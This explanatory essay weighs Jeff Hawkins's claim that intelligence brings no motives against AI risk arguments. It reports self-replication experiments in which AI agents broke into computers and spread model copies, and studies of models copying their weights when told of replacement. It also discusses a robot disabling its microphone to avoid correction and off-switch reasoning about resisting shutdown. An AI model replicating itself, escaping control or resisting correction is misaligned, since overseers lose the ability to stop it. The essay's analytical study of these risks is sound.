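The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent in the nine months between Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 81 percent is based on 36 runs, so the true rate could easily be anything from about 65 to 90 percent, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. Model size does not explain all the progress. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 4 of 31.

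The figures for the Claude and GPT models are for installing a copy of a Qwen model, because their developers keep the weights private. Only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense. The target also had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and most companies would be harder to break into. Even so, getting a copy working was a bigger obstacle than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only 19 percent.

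Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. When they restarted the experiment from a successful copy, the success rate was 9 percent against the second target and 6 percent against the third. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread in turn to computers in the United States, Finland and India with no further human help, and then the researchers stopped it. They ran this demonstration only once, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed.

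The copies could multiply even at low success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each copy makes n attempts before somebody removes it, it leaves np new copies on average, and the population grows when np is greater than 1. At a success rate of 33 percent, that takes more than three attempts per copy, and at 6 percent about seventeen. Software can easily make that many attempts, so defenders would have to find copies quickly as well as make their computers hard to enter.

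In Anthropic's October 2026 report, Zhou and Freeman examined whether replication would need a data centre. They found that GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

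According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers asked GLM-5.2 to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of the five runs and seven in the other, or 39 of 40 in total. As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, the agent was spreading a model other than itself. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the test, so the high score mainly measures how well the agent handles everything else.

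Intelligence helps most in coping with unfamiliar equipment. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with only 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), notes left by earlier agents about what had gone wrong raised the success rate of installation from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. Such notes are also inherited differences that selection could act on, since copies with more useful notes would leave more successors even if their weights were identical.

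A replicator of this kind would be slow. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on fifteen television boxes costing $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 400-token paragraph would take about 17 minutes. They estimated that two million such devices, the size of one real network of hijacked machines, would have about as much computing power as 40 specialised data-centre chips. A large AI company has many thousands of those chips, so the network would not be a rival superintelligence.

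The replicator might still be very hard to get rid of, because there would be no central computer to switch off. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double in number. Going from one infected device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days each if nothing slows it down. People would have that long to notice and respond, and for most of that time few devices would be infected. Hawkins said people could easily change direction if a new threat appeared, but in this case they would have to clean or disconnect devices in very many homes, whose owners may not know anything is wrong.

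### Ability and inclination

In all the Palisade tests, a person told the agent to replicate. Air and colleagues say they measured whether a system can replicate if it tries, not whether it would try. Their results therefore don't test Hawkins's claim that intelligence brings no wish to reproduce. They do count against the idea that machines will be unable to replicate unless somebody builds in the means, since nobody designed Qwen3.6-27B as a replicator.

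The refusals give some support to Hawkins's argument. GPT-5.4 declined the instruction in 46 of 82 runs, which suggests that developers can train a model to refuse such tasks. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B refused in none of its 31 runs, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less.

Companies have meanwhile made replication less prominent in their safety rules. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as an ability that would require stricter safeguards. It reduced this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026, the year Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. A company may reasonably consider other dangers more pressing, but these decisions fit poorly with Hawkins's view that replication was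 the real danger.

Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. The models had access to a cluster, a group of computers that share work. Engineers routinely start extra copies of a program on a cluster when the program has too much to do, so a model could copy itself there as a sensible way to get through the work, with no concern for its own survival. It would then be replicating to serve another goal, without needing anything like an animal's urge to reproduce.

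Baumeister joked in 2015 that if computers had an urge to prolong their existence, they would probably direct their anger at the computer industry, because newer models make old ones obsolete. In another experiment, closer to this scenario, Meinke and colleagues told leading language models in 2024 that they would be replaced, and some of the models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server.

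## 2021: the neocortex as a map without motives

Hawkins does not regard language models as intelligent, so on his view the replication experiments are poor evidence about intelligent machines. *A Thousand Brains* (2021) explains more fully what he would count as an intelligent machine. It presents a new theory of how the neocortex models the world, which Hawkins uses to argue for his old conclusion on the new grounds that a model of the world can guide action but cannot want anything.

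### How thousands of columns recognise one mug

In the 2004 theory, sensory information had to pass up through several regions before the neocortex could represent a whole object. In the Thousand Brains Theory, every cortical column learns models of complete objects by combining what its patch of skin or retina senses with how that patch moves.

Suppose somebody reaches for a coffee mug in the dark. One column receives input from the tip of the index finger, which touches a smooth, curved wall. The wall could belong to a mug, a jar or an unopened soup can. The finger slides up to a thin, open rim, which rules out the can, and then round to a handle, which rules out the jar. The column has to know where each feature is in relation to the others, and not just which features are present, because a bowl also has curved parts, flat parts and a rim. It therefore stores them in a reference frame,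 a set of coordinates fixed to the mug. Once it has learned the mug, it can predict what the finger will feel next, even along a path the finger has never taken.

Hawkins thinks columns track these locations with cells similar to grid cells, which help an animal know where it is in a room. Researchers first found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. His claim that every column in the neocortex has similar cells is still a prediction.

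One finger may need several movements to identify the mug, but a whole hand can often do it in a single grasp. If the thumb's column has narrowed the object down to a mug or a can, and the index finger's column to a mug or a bowl, only the mug fits both. Columns, including those that receive input from the eyes, exchange their candidates through long connections and quickly settle on one, a process Hawkins calls voting. Hawkins told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki that the "thousand" in the title refers to the number of models a person has of any one thing, since only some columns have models of coffee cups.

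Hawkins extends the theory to everything people know, including mathematics and democracy. He believes that columns also arrange these ideas in reference frames, and that thinking is a kind of movement between locations. The evidence for this is much weaker than for touch and sight, but this extension lets him describe the whole neocortex, not only its sensory areas, as a collection of maps.

### The map, the river and the tigers

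Hawkins writes that "a map has no motivations on its own", and that the same is true of the neocortex. A general can use a map to wage war, and a merchant can use the same map to distribute goods. In the interview with Kawasaki, he called the neocortex "emotionless in some sense", because emotions affect it but it does not generate them. An artificial neocortex would therefore contain knowledge of the world, and people would decide how to use it.

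The book illustrates this with an imagined conversation. The old brain is hungry and asks for food. The neocortex replies that two nearby places had food in the past, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where tigers live. It says this calmly and shows no preference. But the old brain associates tigers with danger, so the word "tiger" makes it release chemicals that, in effect, tell the neocortex to stop thinking about that plan.

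The neocortex in this conversation is more like a car's satellite navigation than a paper map. It takes a request, searches its memory for places that would satisfy the request and works out how to reach them. Like a map, satellite navigation doesn't want to go anywhere, so Hawkins's point about final goals still holds. But once somebody enters a destination, a good navigation system may add a fuel stop that nobody asked for. Following the river is an instrumental goal of the same kind, and it comes from the neocortex.

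The neocortex alone provides no motive to avoid the field of tigers, or to reject a plan that would endanger somebody else. Hawkins told Kawasaki that evolution favoured nurturing and friendliness as well as violence, because both can help genes to spread. If cruelty comes from the old brain, much of human kindness probably does too. A machine without an old brain would therefore lack both malice and the feelings that restrain people.

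Hawkins also urges people to use the neocortex to overcome the old brain, for example by resisting urges that once helped their genes but now endanger humanity. This fits the map analogy badly, because a map cannot resist its reader. One could reply that when a dieter refuses cake, one old-brain drive outweighs another, and the neocortex only predicts how the cake will affect the dieter's health. That explains the dieter, but it is harder to apply to Hawkins's own wish to preserve human knowledge even if humanity dies out, since no animal has a drive for that. Either a very general drive has become attached to an abstract idea, or the neocortex has acquired an aim of its own. In both cases the neocortex has helped determine what the person wants.

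### Objections to the old brain and the new brain

Hawkins's division resembles the "triune brain" that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s, in which evolution added a mammalian layer and then the neocortex to a reptilian core. Hawkins told Kawasaki that the phrase "reptilian brain" is a bit of a misnomer and has gone out of favour, but he defended the idea behind it. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, a 2020 article by the psychologist Joseph Cesario and two colleagues, argues that evolution did not stack new parts on old ones. All vertebrates have the same main brain divisions, which different lineages have modified in different ways.

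Hawkins uses the crocodile as an example of an animal with drives but no proper neocortex. However, crocodiles have a counterpart to it in the pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the mammalian neocortex also develops. Birds have a large pallium, and crows and parrots show intelligence without a neocortex, using the pallium to solve difficult problems even though its cells are not arranged in the same six layers.

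The neocortex also depends on its neighbours. The human cerebellum and thalamus grew along with it, and the cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's nerve cells. Hawkins's latest theory gives the thalamus a larger role. A reader who tilts her head by 20 degrees can still read, although the letters fall on the retina at an unfamiliar angle. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes that the thalamus rotates the signals to match the models in the cortical columns. If this is right, a structure outside the neocortex performs a calculation that intelligence needs.

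These objections apply more to the labels than to the argument, which depends only on learning being separable from motivation. An engineer can copy the thalamus's rotation of images without copying hunger, regardless of when either evolved.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the brain as a guide to AI. He thinks Hawkins is right in spirit, but he has redrawn Hawkins's division of the brain according to what each part does. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his version, which has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. It is of little use at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus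 and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its rules in advance, and it sends out the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, whereas Hawkins treats it as a source of aggression in the old brain.

Some evidence supports such a division. A general-purpose learner could be fairly uniform, but a set of instincts for a particular way of life would need many specialised parts. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated animal seek company. This fits Hawkins's view that drives have their own machinery. But Asterisk says that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms, and that testing his theory could require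 very large brain-mapping projects.

The tiger conversation leaves out how the old brain recognises a tiger. Genes cannot specify in advance which cells in a person's neocortex will come to represent tigers, let alone admired colleagues, yet people blush when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For the tiger, it might work like this:

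1. A large animal rushes at a child. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to the looming shape, and the steering subsystem produces fright.
2. One Thought Assessor has the job of predicting fright. It receives signals from many cells in the neocortex, including some that have learned to represent tigers.
3. Those cells were active just before the fright, so their connections to the Thought Assessor become stronger, while connections from irrelevant cells weaken.
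4. Years later, the person merely considers a route past tigers. The same cells become active, the Thought Assessor predicts fright and the steering subsystem reacts to the plan.

This repair makes Hawkins's conclusion less reassuring. The steering subsystem starts with a few simple signals, and learning connects them to ideas that nobody specified. An adult's wants therefore depend on both subsystems, and an engineer who knew every rule in the steering subsystem still could not predict them from those rules alone. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and goals are separate, but he thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of giving a brain-like machine the goals its designers intend.

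Hawkins told Kawasaki that building machines with their own motivations would be really hard, because it would mean recreating the other parts of the brain, and that no one was doing it. Human motivations are hard to recreate because they depend on hundreds of specialised circuits, but a simple substitute is much easier to build. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind trained a system to play Atari video games, using the score as its reward. Asterisk describes the system's design as partly a digital echo of learning from dopamine, one of the brain's reward signals. Such a system has no fear or ambition, but its training favours whatever raises the score.

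### Whether thinking needs motivation

The map analogy holds only if an engineer can leave out motivation and still have a machine that thinks well. Byrnes once found this idea attractive and spent a month or two exploring whether a neocortex without any reward signal could serve as a safe tool. He became less enthusiastic, partly because he came to doubt that such a system would be very capable.

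His reason is that some predictions make themselves true. A learning system can normally discard a bad idea because the idea predicts the wrong thing. But the prediction "I will move my arm" comes true whenever it controls the arm, so its accuracy cannot show whether moving the arm is a good idea. The same applies to thoughts. A mathematician who is stuck might think "I will try a smaller case" or "I will keep going with this equation". Either prediction will be correct if she acts on it, so she needs another way to rank them. Byrnes thinks the brain uses reward for this, so that people learn from experience when to break a problem into parts and when to give up on a dead end. He accepts that simple questions, whose answers come to mind at once, may not need reward.

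The training of language models gives him some support. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment in which it took a model it had trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and for a tidy format. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps. The reward contained almost no information about mathematics. It mostly taught the model which lines of thought to pursue. This is evidence that reward is useful during training, but not that the finished model wants anything.

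The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who had kept their knowledge but lost some of their motivation. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he tells of a man he calls Elliot, whose surgeons removed a brain tumour and damaged tissue at the front of the brain. Elliot's intelligence, memory and language still tested as normal or better. But he could not manage his time at work, lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner and became bankrupt. He also told Damasio that subjects which had once moved him no longer did. In the laboratory, he could list many ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict the result of each. He then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Another patient with similar damage spent most of half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested the second, the patient agreed at once.

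Damasio's colleagues designed a card game to measure the problem. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such heavy penalties that a player loses an average of $250 for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but the player gains an average of $250 for every ten. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, while patients like Elliot keep returning to the bad ones. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found a simpler explanation for part of this behavior. The bad decks look good at first, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the penalties came sooner, the patients did about as well as healthy people.

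Part of this evidence supports Hawkins. Elliot kept an accurate model of the world after he had lost much of his feeling about it, and this made him ineffective rather than dangerous. But the damage was largely in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the neocortex that seems to help people attach value to the options they are considering, which a map does not do. Elliot also still had drives, since he ate and wanted to make money. A closer case of a mind without drives is a woman Damasio calls Mrs T, who lay silent and almost motionless for months after a stroke in another part of the frontal lobes. When she recovered, she said she had really had nothing to say, and Damasio concluded that she had hardly been thinking at all.

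The best reply for Hawkins is that these patients show how evolution wired the human brain, in which the neocortex relies on other parts for signals of value. An engineer could give a machine a rule for deciding what to consider next, such as "take the step that will reduce uncertainty most", without giving it pleasure, fear or an interest in survival. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an intelligent machine to have emotions. But if the machine can also act in the world, its rule for choosing starts to work like a final goal. Hawkins's colleagues have built a small machine that shows this in practice.

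### Goal states in Monty

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit research organisation that Hawkins works with, is turning the theory into software. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) presents the project as an alternative to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that today's leading AI depends on. The first program is called Monty, after Mountcastle. Its sensor modules report what is at one small spot on an object, its motor system moves the sensor, and its learning modules serve as cortical columns, but it has no module for hunger, fear or rank.

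Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) report the fullest tests so far in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. They showed 77 household objects to Monty in a simulator, each from 14 angles. A learning module stores every object as a set of points in a reference frame, each with a location, a surface orientation and details such as colour. To recognise an object, the module starts with many hypotheses about what the object is, how it is turned and where the sensor is on it. After each movement, it raises the score of hypotheses that predicted the new observation and lowers the score of those that got the shape wrong, but it does not penalise a wrong colour.

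Monty identified 98.6 percent of the objects when they were in the same orientations as in training and 93 percent when they were rotated at random. It still recognised 73 percent when Leadholm and colleagues combined random rotations with sensor noise and made every object the same blue. It learned without rewards, which supports Hawkins's claim that a system can build a model of the world without wanting anything. But the researchers gave Monty the name and orientation of each object during training, and its sensor followed a fixed scanning pattern, so they had already made choices that an animal needs curiosity to make.

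During recognition, Monty makes some choices itself. Every learning module contains a "goal-state generator", and a goal state is a location and orientation that the module proposes for the sensor. Suppose the leading hypothesis is a mug and the runner-up is a soup can. The module lays its two models over each other and, for each point i on the mug, finds the distance to the nearest point j on the can. It then picks the point where that distance is greatest:

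target = the point i with the largest value of min over j of |mugᵢ − canⱼ|

If the mug and the can are both 8 centimetres wide and the handle sticks out by 3 centimetres, the distance between their surfaces is about zero along the wall and 3 centimetres at the end of the handle. The module therefore proposes to look where the handle should be. If a handle is there, the object is a mug, and if the sensor finds only empty space, the can becomes more likely. When several modules propose different goal states, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence.

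In Hawkins's own project, goals arise inside the part that corresponds to the neocortex. These goals are instrumental. Nobody programmed Monty to look at handles, and it does so only because that helps it tell a mug from a can. The researchers set the final goal, which was to identify objects, and the margin of confidence at which Monty stops. This division supports both Hawkins's claim that final goals have to come from somewhere else and Bostrom's claim that a capable system will work out intermediate goals for itself.

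The project treats this as more than a convenience of the software. Hawkins and colleagues report that, as far as anyone knows, every column in the neocortex has an output related to movement, and they write that when a column generates movement, "it is to achieve a goal relative to its models". A reply on the project's forum, *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, says the team does not expect any single part of the brain to be responsible for planned behaviour. It suggests, as speculation, that the goal-state generator corresponds to layer 5 of a column. If every part of the neocortex proposes where to go next, the comparison to a map fits poorly.

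The team's example of a longer task is making coffee. Modules for planning a day, kitchen layout, coffee machines and power buttons would each contribute a goal at the right moment. *The Thousand Brains Project* places an "innate requirement" at the top of such a chain, so the team still allows for something like an old brain. But the theory does not yet explain how that requirement would influence the columns below it. Hawkins and colleagues say the neocortex's connections to the striatum are undoubtedly important but outside the scope of their paper, and Byrnes expects to find most of his Thought Assessors in the striatum.

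Monty is not dangerous. It sets goals only one movement ahead, and it has no model of people, electricity or itself, so it cannot infer that being switched off would prevent it from identifying a mug. By August 2026 the team had not yet tested how it would learn objects made of other objects. But the coffee example shows where the design is meant to lead. A module that plans a day sets goals hours ahead, and one that has learned how the power button on a coffee machine works could also learn how the robot's own button works. Whether the robot would then have a reason to protect that button depends on its top-level goal.

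### Hawkins on language models and risk since 2022

Hawkins did not change his mind about what intelligence requires after ChatGPT was released. In Sima's later interview for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, he says that chatbots know only the statistics of text, while people learn by moving about, touching things and seeing what happens. A chatbot can sound as if it has the same knowledge, but it "can only play back text based on what humans have written". He says ChatGPT will always be limited unless it can move and interact with the world. He does not oppose the technology, and Numenta has developed methods that make language models cheaper to run.

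He has kept to this position. According to *AI Isn't Intelligent*, from the podcast Life with Machines, he calls deep learning fancy pattern matching but expects machines that work more like a brain to surpass human intelligence eventually. In February 2026 he appeared in *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?*, from the BBC radio programme The Artificial Human, to explain why his own project might produce machines that understand the world.

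Hawkins is right that most language models learn very differently from a child handling a mug. His description of what they can do is less accurate now. In Palisade's tests, agents took control of computers, dealt with errors and got copies of a model running, which is more than playing back text. He could answer that moving through a computer network is not the kind of movement that produces understanding. But a system that lacks understanding in his sense can still do harm, as he pointed out when he compared intelligent machines with viruses.

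His view of the risk is also unchanged. He told Sima that people would use AI to spread misinformation and fight wars, but he also said, "I don't see any direct existential risk through AI", and referred readers to his book for the reasons. He is even willing to imagine machines that outlast humanity. In *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, Faggella interviewed him about one that would preserve human knowledge. It would have to keep itself working for a very long time, so its designers would need to give it at least one of the aims that Hawkins says machines will lack by default.

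The book's arguments apply to machines built like a neocortex, and Hawkins insists that language models are not. The map analogy therefore cannot show that language models are safe. He has to rely on their limitations to argue that. This is weaker reassurance than he gave in 2015, and it gets weaker as language models become more capable.

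## 2021: would a machine with a goal obey an order to stop?

Hawkins accepts that an intelligent machine is of little use without motivation. In *A Thousand Brains*, he imagines sending robots to do construction work on Mars, and says nobody would want to find them "lying around in the sunlight all day". Their designers have to give them a reason to build. He expects them to do this deliberately, because the artificial neocortex, like a map, has no goals of its own. But once the robots have a goal, their safety depends on whether people can still change it or stop them.

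Hawkins expects manufacturers to train one robot and copy what it has learned into a dozen others. If the first robot had learned a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, the others would pursue that goal too.

### Two improbable conditions

Hawkins describes goal misalignment as a machine pursuing a goal that harms people when they cannot stop it. He illustrates it with Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then doesn't know how to make it stop. When he chops up the broom, he gets more brooms and more water. In the modern version, somebody asks a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips.

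Hawkins argues that a disaster of this kind depends on two improbable conditions:

1. The machine accepts its first request but ignores later ones.
2. It commands enough resources to defeat every human attempt to stop it.

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine to ignore later requests. He compares it to a self-driving car that accepts a destination and then refuses to stop or go anywhere else. The car would also have to lock its doors and disconnect the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the power button. He grants that somebody could build such a car and that it might hurt people, but says it would not threaten humanity unless it also had enough resources.

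To get them, a machine would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport. Hawkins considers blackmail as an alternative. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, and one that ran most of the internet could threaten to disrupt it. He answers that people already guard against each other making such threats, since nobody controls the whole internet and launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person.

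The disaster requires both conditions, but the first may make the second more likely, because a machine that is going to ignore orders has a reason to acquire whatever would help it do so. Any link of this kind makes the combination more likely than it first appears. For example, with invented numbers, if each condition had one chance in ten and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. If the first condition raised the chance of the second to one in two, the chance of both would be one in twenty.

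### Car brakes and other safety features

Hawkins also expects designers to build in safeguards. He doubts that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority, suit every intelligent machine. But he thinks simple safeguards are worth considering in any product. His example is his own car, which normally responds to the pedals but overrides them and brakes if it detects that he is about to hit something.

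Automatic brakes work well partly because the car has no plan that braking would spoil. Steven Byrnes, who revised Hawkins's division of the brain, considers how programmers might stop a more intelligent machine from copying itself. They could add a module that detects and blocks any attempt to copy the machine's source code. But a machine with a reason to copy itself would look for a way around the module, as Omohundro's robot would look for a way around a barrier to its code, and the machine would be much more intelligent than the module.

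Byrnes still favours such modules, especially while a machine is learning the basics and might do damage by accident. He thinks that later they will work only if the machine's own motivation makes it value them or if no intelligence could get past them. Marcus Hutter and colleagues have sketched a barrier of the second kind, with airtight boxes, laser interlocks and Faraday cages, which block radio signals. It might hold a machine that only answers questions, but it could not be used for a robot that has to work outside the box, such as one building on Mars.

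The brakes are also an odd example for Hawkins, because they override the driver's latest instruction. Drivers want this, so disobedience is not always a fault. His colleague Subutai Ahmad pointed out at a Numenta research meeting that a machine that did whatever any random person asked would be very dangerous. Designers therefore need a machine that obeys the right people and refuses the wrong orders, which is much harder to specify than simple obedience.

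### Byrnes's Judge

Byrnes's objection starts from Hawkins's imagined conversation about the tigers, in which the neocortex proposes plans and the old brain accepts or rejects them. Byrnes calls the part that accepts or rejects plans the "Judge", and asks what program engineers would put there to make robots build a settlement on Mars. He reasons as follows:

1. The Judge should not be another intelligent machine that understands the world, because it would then need a motivation of its own and the problem would start again. Byrnes therefore assumes that it is a fairly simple program written by people.
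2. The robot's artificial neocortex works out that the settlement needs a machine to make oxygen. The oxygen machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. There is no lubricant, so the neocortex starts thinking of ways to get some.
3. The Judge has to favour the promising ideas, although it has no idea what a lubricant is. It receives only patterns of activity from the neocortex.
4. It can do this by working backwards. Suppose it already gives a high score to the pattern for a finished settlement. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine leading to a settlement, the Judge stores a high score for the oxygen machine as well. In time it does the same for the gear and the lubricant.
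5. The robot can then look for lubricant without having to keep the whole chain of reasons in mind.

Byrnes thinks the human brain has this kind of mechanism, and a robot would need one for any long project. But the scores can go wrong in two places.

One problem is the rule the Judge starts with. A simple program can't recognise a good settlement, so programmers will have to use an approximation, and a machine that pursues the approximation may behave very differently from one that pursues the real goal. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company. The shareholders threaten to sue unless the Judge's only rule is that a higher share price is better. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions. Meanwhile it learns enough to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price itself, and it prepares to stop anyone from reversing the change.

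In his foreword to Hawkins's own book, the biologist Richard Dawkins gives a real case of the same problem. The old brain drives people to have sex, which for most of evolutionary history was a good proxy for having children. Contraception now allows sex without conception, but the old brain does not detect the difference. Dawkins remarks that putting on a condom would be unbearably painful if it did.

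The Judge's stored scores can also go wrong, because they may no longer match the scores it would give if it saw a plan's real results. A robot that has learned to value lubricant might keep collecting it after the settlement has plenty, much as the agent in Thorstad's example collected keys and ignored the chests. Byrnes offers Hawkins as an example, since Hawkins urges people to thwart the old brain, which helped give him his own motivations. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins recommends this but does not see what might go wrong when engineers put a similar arrangement into a machine.

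AI safety researchers have names for avoiding these two faults. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of a later series on brain-like AI, Byrnes uses "outer alignment" to mean that the reward function matches what the designers want. "Inner alignment" means that the machine's learned estimate of a plan's value matches the reward the plan eventually brings. Designers need both, because a perfect reward function is no help if the machine learns the wrong estimates from it.

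Byrnes's assumption that the Judge must be simple is open to question. When he published the argument, a reader suggested that the Judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans, with no need for motivations of its own. Byrnes accepted the possibility but did not know how anyone would train it. AI companies now do something similar when they train one model on people's preferences and use it to score another model's answers. Such a Judge does have the concept of a lubricant. But it has learned from a limited set of examples, and the model being trained may produce answers that score well without being good, so a cleverer Judge reduces the problem but does not remove it.

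### The coffee robot

A Judge can cause trouble even when it works exactly as its designers intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Byrnes uses it to answer Hawkins's question about why anyone would build a machine that ignores later requests. Suppose the owner decides to ask for tea instead:

1. The robot sees the owner coming and predicts the new order.
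2. It also predicts that, after hearing the order, it will want to fetch only tea, so the coffee will never arrive.
3. The Judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, because nobody has changed its rule yet. It gives a low score to the plan of listening to the owner.
4. The neocortex proposes that the robot turn off its microphone. In this plan the coffee arrives, so the Judge gives it a high score.

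The robot ignores a second request because it judges the future by its present goal, not because anyone designed it to. This is an example of the general argument for instrumental convergence. Hawkins writes that he would have no concerns about unplugging even a conscious machine, since without built-in fears it would not care. The coffee robot would not care either, but like Omohundro's chess robot, it would still have a reason to resist.

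Hawkins discussed the argument at the Numenta meeting, which was partly about Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). He took Russell to mean that a machine with an objective will always find a way to keep people from stopping it, and he found this hard to believe. He said that he too might pursue something aggressively, but if someone asked him to stop, he would say OK.

Byrnes replied on Numenta's forum that this version of the claim was too strong. Some objectives, such as doing whatever a human overseer wants, could lead a machine to let people switch it off. A machine also needs foresight, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to reason across different subjects before it can resist. But he thought Hawkins had overlooked what the robot might do before programmers change its goal. It will pursue the new goal after the change, but it might act beforehand to prevent the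 change. Byrnes compared the robot to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write fiction.

Hawkins's example of a self-driving car suggests a good reply. Its designers can give it the goal of going wherever the passenger last asked, rather than to one fixed destination, so a new request does not conflict with its goal. Most ordinary software accepts new instructions in this way. But even this goal needs careful wording, because if a machine's score depends on how many orders it completes, a difficult order threatens the score and gives the machine a reason to avoid hearing it. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for something like "do what I want you to do", but he worries that they may have no precise way to install such a goal, and that a slightly different one could give the machine a reason to resist correction.

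### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described conditions under which a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can carry out an action at once without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

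Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but the robot doesn't. The expected values are:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action only if it is harmful. The robot accepts being switched off because it can infer from the order that the action would have had a value of −20. More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action, deferring to an informed person has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the most the robot can expect by deciding alone.

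However, asking is worth more only while the robot is in doubt. In the table, the two values stay at +10 and −20, while the robot's confidence that the action is good varies. The last column shows how often the person could decide wrongly before the robot would do better without asking, assuming the person is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to an informed person | Gain from deferring | Human error that cancels the gain |
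|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, and if there is any chance of human error it does better to act at once. The effect of error is easiest to see in the original example. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

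0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This stays above zero until e reaches 43 percent, so an uncertain robot should defer even to a very unreliable supervisor. A robot that is 99 percent sure should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time, which includes many people.

Justified confidence does no harm. But suppose the robot puts the probability that the action is good at 0.99 when it is really 0.6. It will see little point in asking a fallible person, so it will act and lose 2 on average, whereas deferring to an informed person would have gained 6. The robot is therefore least willing to accept correction when it is wrongly sure of itself, which is when people most need to correct it. It will also tend to become more certain as it learns about the person it serves. Designers could keep it uncertain, but a robot that doubted everything would ask constantly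 and get little done.

The person in the game knows whether the action is good. At the Numenta meeting, one of Hawkins's colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, in which a machine would propose its actions and people would approve them. Byrnes liked the idea but asked how programmers could be sure that the proposals would never be false, manipulative or incomplete. A supervisor on Earth might know only what the robots on Mars had reported. Radio signals also take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel each way, and a robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good will not wait if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.2.

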